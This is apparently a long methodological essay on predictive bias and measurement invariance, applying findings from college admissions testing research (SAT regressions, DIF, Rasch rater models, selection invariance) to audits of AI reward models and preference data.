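Mattern and Patterson (2013), in *Test of Slope and Intercept Bias in College Admissions*, responded to the 2010 simulation with real data. They worked for the College Board, which runs the SAT, and analysed over 475,000 students who entered college between 2006 and 2008. Giving each group its own intercept explained an extra 0.4% to 3.2% of the variance in first-year grades, and giving each group its own slope explained a further 0.1% to 1.3%. They called this differential prediction minimal, and again found that grades were overpredicted for Black and Hispanic students and underpredicted for women.

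The journal required Mattern and Patterson to publish their data, which filled a 384-page document. In *Differential Prediction Generalization in College Admissions Testing*, Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce (2016) extracted the numbers and reproduced the original results almost exactly. They then estimated how much the group differences varied between cohorts (each cohort is one entering class at one college).

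The table shows first-year grades, on a four-point scale, for students with average SAT scores and high school grades. A positive difference means the group named first earned higher grades. The spread is the standard deviation of the difference across cohorts, after removing sampling error. The share with the opposite sign is a new estimate that assumes the true differences are normally distributed.

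| Comparison | Average difference in grades | Spread between cohorts | Estimated share with the opposite sign | Cohorts with a significant intercept difference | Cohorts with a significant slope difference on high school grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | +0.15 | 0.05 | Under 1% | 81% | 22% |
| Black and White students | −0.19 | 0.09 | 2% | 62% | 40% |
| Hispanic and White students | −0.10 | 0.07 | 8% | 41% | 25% |

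Aguinis and colleagues concluded in 2016 that differential prediction does not generalize from one college to another. This is true of its size, but its direction is quite consistent for students with average marks. The direction is less consistent for students with higher or lower marks, because the slope on high school grades also varies. For Black students whose high school grades were one point below average, the average difference shrinks to −0.05, and the same kind of calculation puts nearly two in five cohorts above zero. In every comparison, at least two-thirds of the variation between cohorts was noise from sample size, the mix of groups and similar factors.

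In *New research uncovers hidden bias in college admissions tests* (2016), a press release from Indiana University, Aguinis agreed that the averages matched Mattern and Patterson's but added that hundreds of thousands of students had probably lost places or scholarships because of their ethnicity or gender. The data can't support that estimate, because they cover only students who had enrolled at a college, and the published counts include every student in a cohort with a significant difference, whether or not the difference affected that student.

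The same data give a rough idea of how much overprediction comes from random error in the predictors. In calculations from the correlations that Aguinis and colleagues reproduced, whether a student was Black or White explained an extra 0.7% of the variance in grades before the correction for that error and 0.5% after it. Because explained variance grows with the square of a difference, this implies that the difference shrank by about a sixth. The published correlations are rounded, so the true reduction could be anything from zero to about a third. The formula for the artifact gives a similar estimate. With a slope of 0.6, a reliability of 0.9 and a one-standard-deviation gap in marks, the shift is 0.06 standard deviations. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, that is about 0.04 points, or a fifth of the 0.19-point difference. The artifact explains even less of women's underprediction,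 because men's and women's average marks are much closer together.

Explained variance also makes a difference look smaller when it affects a small group. Black students made up 9% of the Black and White students compared. A difference of 0.19 points is more than a quarter of a standard deviation for each of them, but it accounts for only about 0.6% of the variance in everyone's grades. Similarly, a gap that affects a small group barely changes a reward model's overall agreement rate.

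Aguinis and Culpepper made the strongest claim of widespread bias in 2023. They combined SAT scores and high school grades into one composite and compared the three regression equations by AIC. The equation with different slopes and intercepts for each group had the lowest AIC in all 247 cohorts used to compare Black and White students and all 264 used to compare Hispanic and White students.

Even a tiny difference can pass this test. The average cohort in the Black–White comparison had about 1,350 students, and at that size a slope difference lowers the AIC if it explains roughly 0.1% of the variance in grades. So every cohort could show some bias even if accounting for it barely improves the predictions. Mattern and Patterson reported how much separating the groups improved the predictions, while Aguinis and Culpepper reported only which equation had the lowest AIC.

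Even so, it is surprising that AIC favoured different slopes in all 247 cohorts. The average cohort had about 120 Black students, and in the 2016 analysis the slopes on individual predictors differed significantly in 13% to 40% of cohorts. AIC is more lenient than a significance test, but it would need a 99.7% chance of favouring different slopes in each cohort to have an even chance of doing so in all 247. In Aguinis and Culpepper's simulations with 1,000 people, AIC on average favoured equal slopes when the true difference was below 0.05. Combining the predictors may make slope differences easier to detect, but probably not by enough to explain the result, so it needs an independent check.

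Dahlke and Sackett also argued for combining predictors in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors* (2021). Colleges and employers usually combine several pieces of information, so an error on one predictor can offset an error on another. Using the effect size dMod, they concluded that the familiar overprediction of minority performance does generalize across colleges. Dahlke's dissertation had reached the same conclusion about ethnic groups and extended it to men and women. The College Board paid for the 2021 study, and Sackett had consulted for it. The conclusion still fits the 2016 estimates, which vary more in size than in direction.

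### Hispanic applicants and the choice of corrections

For Hispanic job applicants, even the direction of the prediction error depends on the statistical corrections. In *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants*, Berry, Zhao and colleagues (2019) pooled performance data from 305 samples, with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 White workers. They corrected the performance gap for range restriction and combined it with estimates from other research of the gap in test scores and the correlation between scores and performance. In most versions of the model, tests underpredicted Hispanic applicants' performance, by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

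Sackett, Zhang and Berry, who had led that study, reported the opposite in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (2021). In the 119 studies they found that supplied all three numbers for the same workers, tests overpredicted Hispanic workers' performance by 0.04 to 0.20 standard deviations, depending on the corrections.

The sign in the formula for overprediction can easily change. Suppose the test gap is 0.8 and the correlation is 0.5, so the reference group's line predicts a performance gap of 0.4. If the real gap is 0.2, the test underpredicts the other group's performance by 0.2. If the real gap is 0.5, it overpredicts by 0.1. The test gap was 0.83 in the earlier study and 0.76 in the later one. With a correlation of 0.5, that difference changes the result by less than 0.04, so it was not the main source of the disagreement.

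Taking all three numbers from the same workers is the better design, because a mismatch between samples can't create a difference. But workers who already have a job may not resemble the people who applied for it. Sackett and colleagues did not correct the test gap for range restriction because about 83% of the studies had tested existing employees. Oh and colleagues objected in 2023 that employers rarely hire at random, so some restriction must have occurred even if they never used this test. Sackett and colleagues replied that the applicant data needed for a correction are usually missing. Overprediction is the better-supported result for the workers in these studies, but the result for applicants is uncertain without those data.

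### What makes slopes differ

A slope difference can also arise without any difference in how true scores relate to performance. Aguinis and Culpepper split the observed difference between the focal group (F) and the reference group (R) into its sources:

slope difference = (βF × rF − βR × rR) + (νF − νR).

Here β is the slope on true scores, r is the exam's reliability in that group, and ν is the contribution of omitted variables that affect performance and vary with true scores.

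Suppose β is 0.5 in both groups, but reliability is 0.9 in the reference group and 0.7 in the focal group. With no omitted variables, the observed slopes are 0.45 and 0.35. The exam predicts less well in the focal group only because that group's marks contain more noise. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, Dahlke and Sackett found lower reliability for Black students than for White students.

Now suppose the reliability is 0.9 in both groups, but in the reference group the students with high true scores also get better academic advice. The advice raises their grades further, which might add 0.05 to that group's slope. An analyst who left advice out of the regression would find slopes of 0.50 and 0.45 and attribute the difference to the exam.

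The intercept difference depends on all of these terms, on the groups' average true scores, and on any difference in performance between members of the two groups whose true score is zero. Many explanations can therefore fit the same pair of regression lines. Aguinis and Culpepper suggest several, including extra tutoring for some groups, differences in course difficulty, and different expectations about whether good marks will lead to opportunities. They call these likely causes but did not test which of them produced the differences in the College Board data.

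Some proposed causes would push the average result the other way. Stereotype threat, the worry that a poor performance will confirm a stereotype about one's group, may lower exam marks. If it lowered marks but not later grades, the marks would underpredict those grades. Tests overpredict Black students' grades on average, so unless stereotype threat also lowers grades, its effect must be smaller than that of the influences working in the opposite direction.

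### The high school behind the mark

High schools are a good example of an omitted variable. *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* (Mbekeani and Koretz, 2024) studied students who finished public high school in New York City in 2011 and enrolled in the City University of New York. After accounting for school characteristics, it found no difference in overprediction between ethnic groups within the same high school. Overprediction was instead associated with a school's proportion of Black and Hispanic students.

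For example, suppose two schools each send 100 students to college, one with 80 Black and 20 White students and the other with 20 Black and 80 White students. Everyone from the mostly Black school earns 0.15 points less than the common line predicts, and everyone from the mostly White school 0.15 points more. Within each school, Black and White students with the same mark earn the same grades. But across both schools, the line overpredicts Black students' grades and underpredicts White students' grades, each by 0.09 points on average.

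Despite this result, a college that uses one line for everybody will still overpredict Black students' grades on average. But the result suggests that the college should look for the cause in what schools provide, and that adjusting predictions by ethnicity would make them worse for some students. In the example, the adjustment would lower predictions for the 20 Black students from the mostly White school, who already do better than the common line predicts. The evidence comes from one city and one university system, so the pattern may differ elsewhere.

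Outcomes can also differ because of what happens after admission. Aguinis and Culpepper cite a study of about 110,000 students at six research universities. Among students who intended to take a science or engineering degree, 48% of White men completed one, compared with 35% of women from underrepresented groups. The study also found that gaps remained among students with similar preparation and passing grades in the introductory courses. If the university contributes to such gaps, its contribution appears in the regression as overprediction by the exam.

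### Which artifacts carry over to reward models

An audit of a reward model can lack statistical power even with thousands of preference pairs if those pairs come from few people. Slope estimates from about 120 Black students per cohort were unreliable, and some of PRISM's religious groups have only three to six people. Finding no slope difference in such a small group is almost no evidence that the slopes are equal.

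Unstable scores, such as verdicts that change with the order of the responses, can create false differences between groups that judge different pairs. Suppose the random error in a reward margin has a variance of 0.25. If the true margins in the reference group's pairs have a variance of 1, the reliability of the measured margins is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the focal group compares closer pairs, whose true margins have a variance of 0.25, the reliability is only 0.5. With a true slope of 1 in both groups, the estimated slopes would be about 0.8 and 0.5, even though the groups respond to quality in the same way. When both groups judge the same pairs, the error flattens both slopes by the same proportion.

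Choices between pairs have no group intercept, so the exam artifact reappears as a false tilt towards or away from a feature. By the same algebra, its approximate size in log-odds is

slope × (1 − reliability) × (difference in average true margin).

For length, the last term is the difference between the two groups' pairs in how much better the longer response is on average. If it is better by 1 in the reference group's pairs and by 0 in the focal group's, then with a slope of 1 and a reliability of 0.8, the focal group will seem to dislike long responses by an extra 0.2. When the two responses are about equally likely to be chosen, that changes the probability by about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the typical gap between regions in Li and colleagues' audit.

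Range restriction does more damage if a developer removes pairs on which raters disagree. Colleges select students mainly by their marks, which are predictors in the regression, but this filter selects pairs by the raters' choices, which are the criterion. Suppose one rater from each group judges every pair, and the reward model always scores response A higher. The reference group chooses A 90% of the time and the focal group 40% of the time, so the agreement gap is 50 points. If the raters choose independently, both pick A in 36% of pairs and both pick B in 6%. When the developer keeps only those pairs, the model's agreement with each group is 86% (36 out of 42). The gap is now zero because the filter has removed every pair on which the two raters differed.

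Differences in what groups ask about can contribute to an agreement gap, much as differences in high schools can contribute to errors in predicted grades. Comparing groups within topics removes that part of the gap. But a group that asks more often about topics the model predicts badly still gets worse predictions overall, just as a college that uses one regression line for all students still overpredicts the grades of students from some high schools.

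## Does the same score mean the same thing in every group?

The same score often means different things in different groups, even when it predicts equally well for all of them. Cleary's regression compares the later grades of people with equal scores, while a test of measurement invariance compares the scores of people with equal ability. When groups differ in ability, an imperfect score generally can't pass both tests, so anyone auditing a reward model has to decide which test suits the model's use.

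### Weak, strong and strict invariance

Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, gives the general definition as

P(X | ξ, G) = P(X | ξ).

X is the observed score, ξ (xi) is the person's true standing, and G is the group. Among people with the same true standing, scores have the same distribution in every group.

Nobody can observe ξ directly, so psychologists infer it from several scores that should all reflect it, such as the subtests of an exam. They usually assume that each score follows a straight line:

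X = τ + λξ + error.

The loading λ is how much the score rises when true standing rises by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected score of someone whose true standing is zero. Psychologists then check which of these numbers the groups share:

- Weak invariance requires equal loadings.
- Strong invariance, also called scalar invariance, requires equal loadings and equal intercepts.
- Strict invariance also requires the errors to have equal variances.

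Suppose an exam has a loading of 10, an intercept of 50 and errors with a standard deviation of 5 in the reference group. Someone with a true standing of 1 can expect a mark of 60. If the focal group has the same intercept but a loading of 6, someone there with the same true standing can expect 56, and the shortfall grows as true standing rises. If the loadings are equal but the focal group's intercept is 47, everyone in that group can expect 3 points less than someone in the reference group with the same true standing.

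If only the errors differ, with a standard deviation of 10 in the focal group, both people have an expected score of 60, but luck affects the focal group member's score more. With a pass mark of 65, the reference group member passes 16% of the time and the focal group member 31%. For this reason, Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, argued that fair admissions require strict invariance. According to Sočan, most researchers settle for strong invariance because it is enough for comparing group averages.

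### The SAT mathematics test

Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, used College Board data published by Mattern and Patterson to check the SAT for measurement invariance. They treated the reading, writing and mathematics subtests as measures of one general ability, then tested whether students with the same general ability had the same expected mathematics and writing scores in every group.

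For mathematics, they rejected equal intercepts at the 1% level in 74.5% of the comparisons between Black and White students (184 of 247 cohorts) and 29.9% of those between Hispanic and White students (79 of 264). For writing, they rejected equal intercepts in no cohort. Black students' mathematics scores averaged 0.35 standard deviations below those of White students with the same general ability, and Hispanic students' scores averaged 0.19 below.

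These gaps may reflect real differences in knowledge rather than a fault in the test. To estimate general ability, the researchers had to assume that one subtest was invariant, and they chose reading. The analysis therefore compares the group gap in mathematics with the group gap in reading. If a group's schools taught mathematics worse than reading, its members would know less mathematics than their reading scores suggest, and this difference would appear in the model as measurement bias. Culpepper and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also assumed equal loadings, and their method could not test for equal error variances.

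The mathematics gap is also unlikely to have caused the overprediction in exam research. If mathematics scores were too low for Black students' ability, they would lead to underprediction, as stereotype threat would. Culpepper and colleagues suggest a link because a regression on observed scores had significantly different intercepts for Black and White students (at the 5% level) in 66% of the cohorts with a mathematics gap and 34% of those without one. Cohort size alone could produce this pattern, since any difference is easier to detect with more students.

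They also repeated the grade regression using two-stage least squares, with an estimate of general ability that removes random error from the scores. About a quarter of the significant intercept differences lost significance (41 of 153 for Black students and 27 of 109 for Hispanic students), probably in part because this method is less precise than ordinary regression. But the average difference barely changed, from −0.19 to −0.17 grade points for Black students and from −0.10 to −0.09 for Hispanic students. These averages suggest that random error explains about a tenth of the overprediction, which is near the low end of the range estimated from the 2016 data.

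### Prompts as exam questions

Measurement can also fail on a single question. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) when people from two groups answer it differently despite matching on what the whole test measures. The matching is necessary because a group that knows less algebra will do worse even on a fair algebra question.

A classic check is the Mantel–Haenszel method, which Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published in 1959 for medical studies. For an exam question, it sorts people into bands by total score, compares the groups' odds of a right answer within each band, and combines the results into one odds ratio.

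To apply it to a reward model, we treat each person as an examinee and each prompt, with its two responses, as a question. The "right answer" is the response with the higher reward. Suppose 300 people judge the same 21 pairs of responses. One prompt asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home, and the model gives the higher reward to the response that recommends the move. The table, which uses invented numbers, sorts people by how often they agreed with the model on the other 20 pairs.

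| Agreements on the other 20 pairs | Reference: agree | Reference: disagree | Focal: agree | Focal: disagree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–11 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 12–15 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| 16–20 | 56 | 14 | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The combined odds ratio is

Σ(reference agree × focal disagree / N) / Σ(reference disagree × focal agree / N),

where N is the number of people in the band, here always 100. This gives (8 + 8 + 5.6) / (4 + 4 + 2.8) = 2. Among people who usually agree with the reward model equally often, the reference group has twice the odds of agreeing with it about the care home.

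Without matching, 68% of the reference group and 46% of the focal group agree with the model on this prompt, a gap of 22 points. If focal group members had agreed as often as reference group members in the same band, their rate would have been 62%. So 6 points of the gap reflect the focal group's lower agreement overall, and 16 points are specific to the prompt. The Mantel–Haenszel test gives a p-value of about 0.009, which is convincing for a prompt chosen in advance. But an auditor who tested all 21 prompts would expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, and this result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction.

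DIF shows which prompts a gap is concentrated in, but not how large the gap is overall. If the odds of agreement were half as high in the focal group on every prompt, its members' total scores would also be lower, so no prompt would stand out after matching people on those totals. The method also needs people to judge the same pairs, which rules out datasets like PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts.

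Exam developers use DIF to screen questions for faults, but a prompt with DIF isn't necessarily faulty. Unlike the right answer to an algebra question, the "right answer" about the care home is only the one that the reward model scored higher. The focal group may simply believe that children should look after their parents at home.

### What is a reward supposed to measure?

An exam is meant to measure ability, while a reward model's score could be meant to measure the quality of a response or the strength of a person's preference.

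If the score is meant to measure quality, which is a property of the response, then the groups are groups of responses, such as those in two dialects. Invariance then means that equally good responses have the same distribution of rewards in both dialects. Testing this requires a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model and valid for everyone. *Rejected Dialects* approximated one by changing the dialect and keeping the content. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) instead uses item response theory to estimate the quality of summaries from ratings, separately from how hard each summary is to judge. A common standard is plausible for summaries, which can be checked against a source text, but much less plausible for advice about marriage or religion.

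If the reward margin is meant to measure how strongly a person prefers one response to another, invariance means that pairs on which people have equally strong preferences have the same distribution of margins in every group of people. One choice per pair isn't enough to test this, because it shows which response a person prefers but not how strongly, and the choice may be a mistake. Ratings or repeated choices help, but they have to be comparable between people.

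The choice of standard can change which group appears to be the problem. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings of AI-generated images on a scale from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). It grouped the raters by ethnicity, age and gender, and measured how reliably a higher rating from each group indicated greater true severity.

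True severity can't be observed, so the study used two substitutes. When the substitute was experts' verdicts under written guidelines, higher ratings from Latinx and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater severity. When it was the judgments of the rest of the crowd, higher ratings from Black groups were the least reliable sign. Both analyses used the same ratings from each group.

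Mishra and colleagues object to standard item response models because these put everyone on one scale and treat differences in perception as error. The same objection applies to treating quality as the true standing for a reward model, because if the experts who define quality are mostly from one group, another group's tastes will look like noise. Treating preference as the true standing avoids this, but then a single reward per response will rarely be invariant across groups. Suppose one group likes long answers, another likes short ones, and the reward model has learned the first group's taste. Its margins will be large for pairs the first group feels strongly about, but the second group's equally strong preferences will often have small or negative margins.

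### Raters who use the scale differently

The ratings that an audit uses as its criterion may not be invariant either. Psychologists often study this with the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how strict each rater is:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k.

The left side is the log-odds that a rater gives category k rather than the category below it. On the right, θ is the standing of the thing being rated, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the rater's severity, and τ_k is the threshold for category k.

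Suppose two people rate how helpful a response is, and θ − δ − τ_k is 1 for the step from "helpful" to "very helpful". If the choice is between those two categories, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of choosing "very helpful" (odds of exp(1), or 2.7 to 1), and a rater with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance. A group that is more severe on average will therefore have a lower intercept in a regression of ratings on rewards.

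*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) notes that testing frameworks treat an automated scorer as one more rater whose severity needs checking. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) checked the severity of nine LLMs that rate hate speech. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. They kept the scale that the human ratings had established and estimated where each LLM fell on it.

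All nine LLMs were less severe than the median person, which here means that they called comments hateful more readily. Their severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a severity adjustment for each of the 126 combinations of LLM and target group, and 82 were statistically significant. Every LLM flagged comments about Muslims more readily than its overall severity implied, while comments about gay people generally had to be more hateful before the LLMs flagged them. The same LLM rating can therefore correspond to different degrees of hatefulness for different target groups.

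High agreement between raters doesn't rule out such problems. On the question about violence, the LLMs agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the thresholds between their response categories were out of order, so a higher category did not consistently require a more violent comment.

*Rating the Raters* compares LLMs with people in general, so it doesn't show whether groups of people use the scale differently. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that women gave images an average harm score of 1.08 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.85 for men. Women may have seen more harm, or they may have used higher numbers for the same harm. Either way, the difference would count as severity in a Rasch model. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need some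 images that men and women are known to find equally harmful, just as Culpepper and colleagues needed a subtest they could assume was fair.

A person's severity can vary with the topic. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that people were more likely to label a post as hate speech when it mentioned a social group they considered competent. An auditor can subtract each person's average rating, but this removes only the part of severity that stays the same across topics.

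Raters can also differ in consistency, although *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that the standard Rasch model assumes they don't. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) tested all three levels of invariance between younger and older raters. They asked 170 people to judge a hateful post and a neutral one on items such as whether the post encouraged violence. Loadings (p = 0.36) and intercepts (p = 0.82) did not differ significantly between the age groups, but error variances did (p = 0.00003).

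Unequal error variances show only that one group's answers are more scattered around the model's predictions. They don't show that older people have different beliefs about violent content, which Sang and Stanton took them as evidence for. The results for loadings and intercepts are weak evidence that these are equal across groups, because only 27 raters were in the older group. A difference in scatter would still matter for an audit, because noisier choices lower a group's agreement rate and slope.

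### Why measurement and prediction conflict

In the 1990s, the psychologist Roger Millsap showed that when groups differ in their true level of a trait, a test generally can't both measure the trait the same way in every group (invariant measurement) and predict an outcome the same way in every group (invariant prediction). *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998) proves part of this. It gives conditions under which regression intercepts can differ between groups even though the test and the criterion it predicts measure the same thing in the same way for everyone.

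Suppose a developer compares a new chatbot with an old one on prompts from two groups of users. For each prompt, the reward margin is the new response's reward minus the old one's, and the preference is how strongly the user favours the new response. Within each group, both have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Both average zero in the reference group and −0.5 in the focal group, where the new chatbot does worse against the old one.

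With a correlation of 0.6, the expected preference at a margin m is 0.6m in the reference group and −0.5 + 0.6(m + 0.5), or 0.6m − 0.2, in the focal group. At the same margin, focal group members therefore like the new response 0.2 less on average, so the reward model seems to score the new chatbot too high on their prompts.

The regression can also be run the other way, predicting the margin from the preference. For a preference of strength p, the expected margin is 0.6p in the reference group and 0.6p − 0.2 in the focal group. When members of both groups like the new response equally, the expected margin is 0.2 lower for the focal group, so the reward model seems to penalise that group. The same data can therefore support a charge of favouritism or of bias against the group, depending on the direction of the regression.

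Both results come from regression to the mean. The best guess lies closer to the group's average, which is lower in the focal group, whether we estimate the preference from the margin or the margin from the preference.

Changing how harshly the reward model scores the focal group can remove one of the differences but not both. In the table, the difference in average preference stays at −0.5 while the difference in average margin varies. Each entry is the focal group's value minus the reference group's.

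| Average margin | Preference at the same margin | Margin at the same preference |
|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | −0.32 | 0 |
| −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| −0.83 | 0 | −0.53 |

In the top row, the reward model overpredicts the focal group's preferences by 0.32 even though measurement is invariant. Prediction is invariant in the bottom row only because the model takes 0.53 off the margin of responses that the focal group likes as much as the other group does. Both differences can be zero only if the groups have the same average preference or the correlation is perfect.

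Sočan derives the size of the problem for a score that already has strong invariance. Setting the reference group's average true standing to zero, the focal group's expected standing at a given score differs from the reference group's by

κ(1 − ω_F) + (ω_F − ω_R)C.

Here κ is the focal group's average true standing, ω is the score's reliability in each group, and C is how far the score lies above the reference group's average, converted to the scale of true standing. In the top row of the table, the reliability is the squared correlation, 0.36, so the difference is −0.5 × 0.64 = −0.32. With a reliability of 0.9, it would be only −0.05. Random error causes this difference, just as it produces a spurious intercept in exam regressions.

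The second term matters even if the groups have the same average. If reliability is 0.8 in the reference group and 0.5 in the focal group, the expected true standing for a score of C = 2 is 1.6 in the reference group and 1.0 in the focal group. Strong invariance therefore doesn't justify treating two people from different groups with the same score as equally able, although Sočan notes that researchers and testing guidelines often assume it does.

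The conflict is milder for most preference data. If the order of the two responses is arbitrary, both the margin and the preference average zero in every group. A reward model can then pass both tests if the groups' preferences are equally strong and equally correlated with the margins. The conflict returns when response A is always a particular kind of response, such as the new chatbot's answer, a refusal or a response in African American Language.

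### Invariant scores, unequal error rates

Invariant measurement also doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups when a score decides who or what passes. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, proved this for tests that select people. The same reasoning applies when a developer keeps only responses above a certain reward, for example as training data.

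Suppose every response in two languages is good enough to keep. In one language, 80% of the responses have a quality of 1 and 20% have a quality of 2. In the other language, the proportions are reversed. The reward equals quality plus random error with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer discards responses with a reward below zero. In both languages, this discards 16% of the responses with a quality of 1 and 2% of those with a quality of 2. But it discards 13% of all responses in the first language and 5% in the second, because more of the first language's responses are close to the cutoff.

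Borsboom and colleagues compared four rates: the share of suitable candidates that the test accepts (sensitivity), the share of unsuitable candidates that it rejects (specificity), the share of accepted candidates who are suitable, and the share of rejected candidates who are unsuitable. If the groups are equally spread out, sensitivity and the share of accepted candidates who are suitable are higher in the group with the higher average. The other two rates are higher in the group with the lower average. In simulations with group averages one standard deviation apart, sensitivity differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

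*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects the part of the proof that covers groups with different spreads. In one case, the group with the larger spread has the higher specificity and the higher share of rejected candidates who are unsuitable, but the original paper had named the other group. The result also depends on how far each group's average is from the cutoff, measured in that group's own standard deviations. The original paper had hidden this by setting the cutoff to zero. The main conclusion still holds, and Heesen and Romeijn extend it to many distributions besides the normal one.

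Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Chouldechova, published a related result in computer science in 2017. Suppose a filter accepts 80% of good responses and rejects 80% of bad ones in both languages. If half the responses in one language are good, 80% of the accepted ones will be good. If only a fifth are good in the other language, 50% of the accepted ones will be good. Heesen and Romeijn point out that measurement invariance is a stronger requirement than the equal error rates in this example. It requires the filter to treat responses of the same quality identically in both languages, at every level of quality. In general, four rates then differ between groups: the share of good responses accepted, the share of bad responses rejected, the share of accepted responses that are good, and the share of rejected responses that are bad.

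### Choosing a criterion for a reward model

Borsboom and colleagues argue that bias should mean a failure of measurement invariance, partly because equal prediction can require treating groups unequally. If a group has a lower average ability, a test developer could achieve equal prediction by adding questions that are biased against it, as in the bottom row of the table. They also object that the results of judging bias by prediction depend on an arbitrary choice of outcome and of when to measure it, and that swapping the predictor and the outcome in the regression can reverse the conclusion.

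Decisions depend on observed scores, since nobody sees an applicant's true ability. Culpepper and colleagues accept that many researchers prefer prediction for this reason, but they recommend checking both. The objection about arbitrary outcomes is also weaker for reward models, because developers train them to predict choices. It still applies, though, because people may choose a flattering answer and later regret following it.

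When a developer uses rewards to estimate what current users will prefer, it is better to judge the rewards by how well they predict users' choices. If a benchmark converts reward margins into an expected win rate for a new chatbot, the same margin should mean the same probability that a user chooses the chatbot's response, whichever group the user belongs to. Otherwise the benchmark will overstate how much some groups like the chatbot.

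Measurement invariance is a more suitable standard when people are scored on their own work, as when an LLM judge marks their essays. The statistician Howard Wainer, quoted by Borsboom and colleagues, distinguishes tests used as measurements from tests used as contests. Diagnosis is a kind of measurement, so a doctor should use all relevant information, including the patient's group. In a contest, it would be unfair to rank one of two equally good essays lower because students from the writer's group usually write worse ones.

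Training a chatbot is a harder case because it changes the responses that the reward model scores. Suppose responses in a dialect are worse on average, and the reward model applies the penalty of 0.53 that makes prediction equal. If training improves those responses until users like them as much as the others, the penalty remains, and the model underpredicts users' preferences for them by 0.32. A reward model with measurement invariance would at first overpredict those preferences by 0.32, but its error would disappear as the responses improved. This is a reason to prefer measurement invariance for training, as long as the relation between quality and reward stays the same while the responses change.

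A developer who filters training data with a fixed reward cutoff should estimate, for each language or dialect, how many good responses the filter discards and how many bad ones it keeps. Neither criterion replaces this direct check, which requires judgments from people who use the language or dialect, on a sample that includes discarded responses.

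## Why would a reward model predict one group worse?

An agreement gap that remains after the statistical checks can have at least five causes. The group's choices may be less consistent, or its preferences may conflict with those of a larger group. The training data may contain too few of the group's choices. The reward model may have inherited values from its base model, the language model it was built from. The reward model may lack information about who is asking. Better training can remove some of these causes, but others would leave a gap even with the best possible model.

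### Noisier choices

People don't always repeat their choices. Suppose someone has a stable preference between two responses but picks the wrong one 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two choices match if both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A perfect model, which always gives the higher reward to the response that the person really prefers, agrees with any single choice 90% of the time. In general, if people repeat a share c of their choices, the ceiling on the agreement rate is

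ceiling = (1 + √(2c − 1)) / 2.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides an estimate of c. Ten people compared responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response 68% of the time, which implies a ceiling of 80%. They repeated 73.9% of their choices when they had first called the response "much better" (a ceiling of 85%) and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better" (a ceiling of 71%).

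These ceilings are rough. Sampling error alone would allow an overall ceiling from 68% to 87%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the choices came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some may have switched to that answer without reversing their preference.

The formula also assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair. If they instead had a firm preference on 36% of pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still repeat 68% of their choices, but a perfect model would agree with only 68% of those choices. A repeat rate of 68% therefore means the ceiling is between 68% and 80%.

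Noise also lowers the agreement rate of an imperfect model. Let a be the share of pairs on which the model matches people's stable preferences, and f the share of choices that they flip at random. Then

agreement = 0.5 + (2a − 1)(1 − 2f) / 2.

If a model predicts two groups' real preferences equally well (a = 0.8), but one group flips 10% of its choices and the other flips 20%, the agreement rates are 74% and 68%. That six-point gap is about as large as the median gap between regions in Li and colleagues' audit.

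Demographic groups probably don't differ this much in consistency. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. When a PRISM participant rated nearly identical material more than once, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. But demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were. The analysis could rule out moderate and large effects, but not small ones.

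Inconsistent raters can also differ from consistent ones in their average judgment. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the other half did, so a developer who weights annotators by reliability could also favour one point of view. Part of the difference may come from the limits of the rating scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

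People can also fail to notice when someone changes their choice, which psychologists call choice blindness. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the response they had rejected on the next page as if they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why it was better. Participants missed the swap in 91% of the 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

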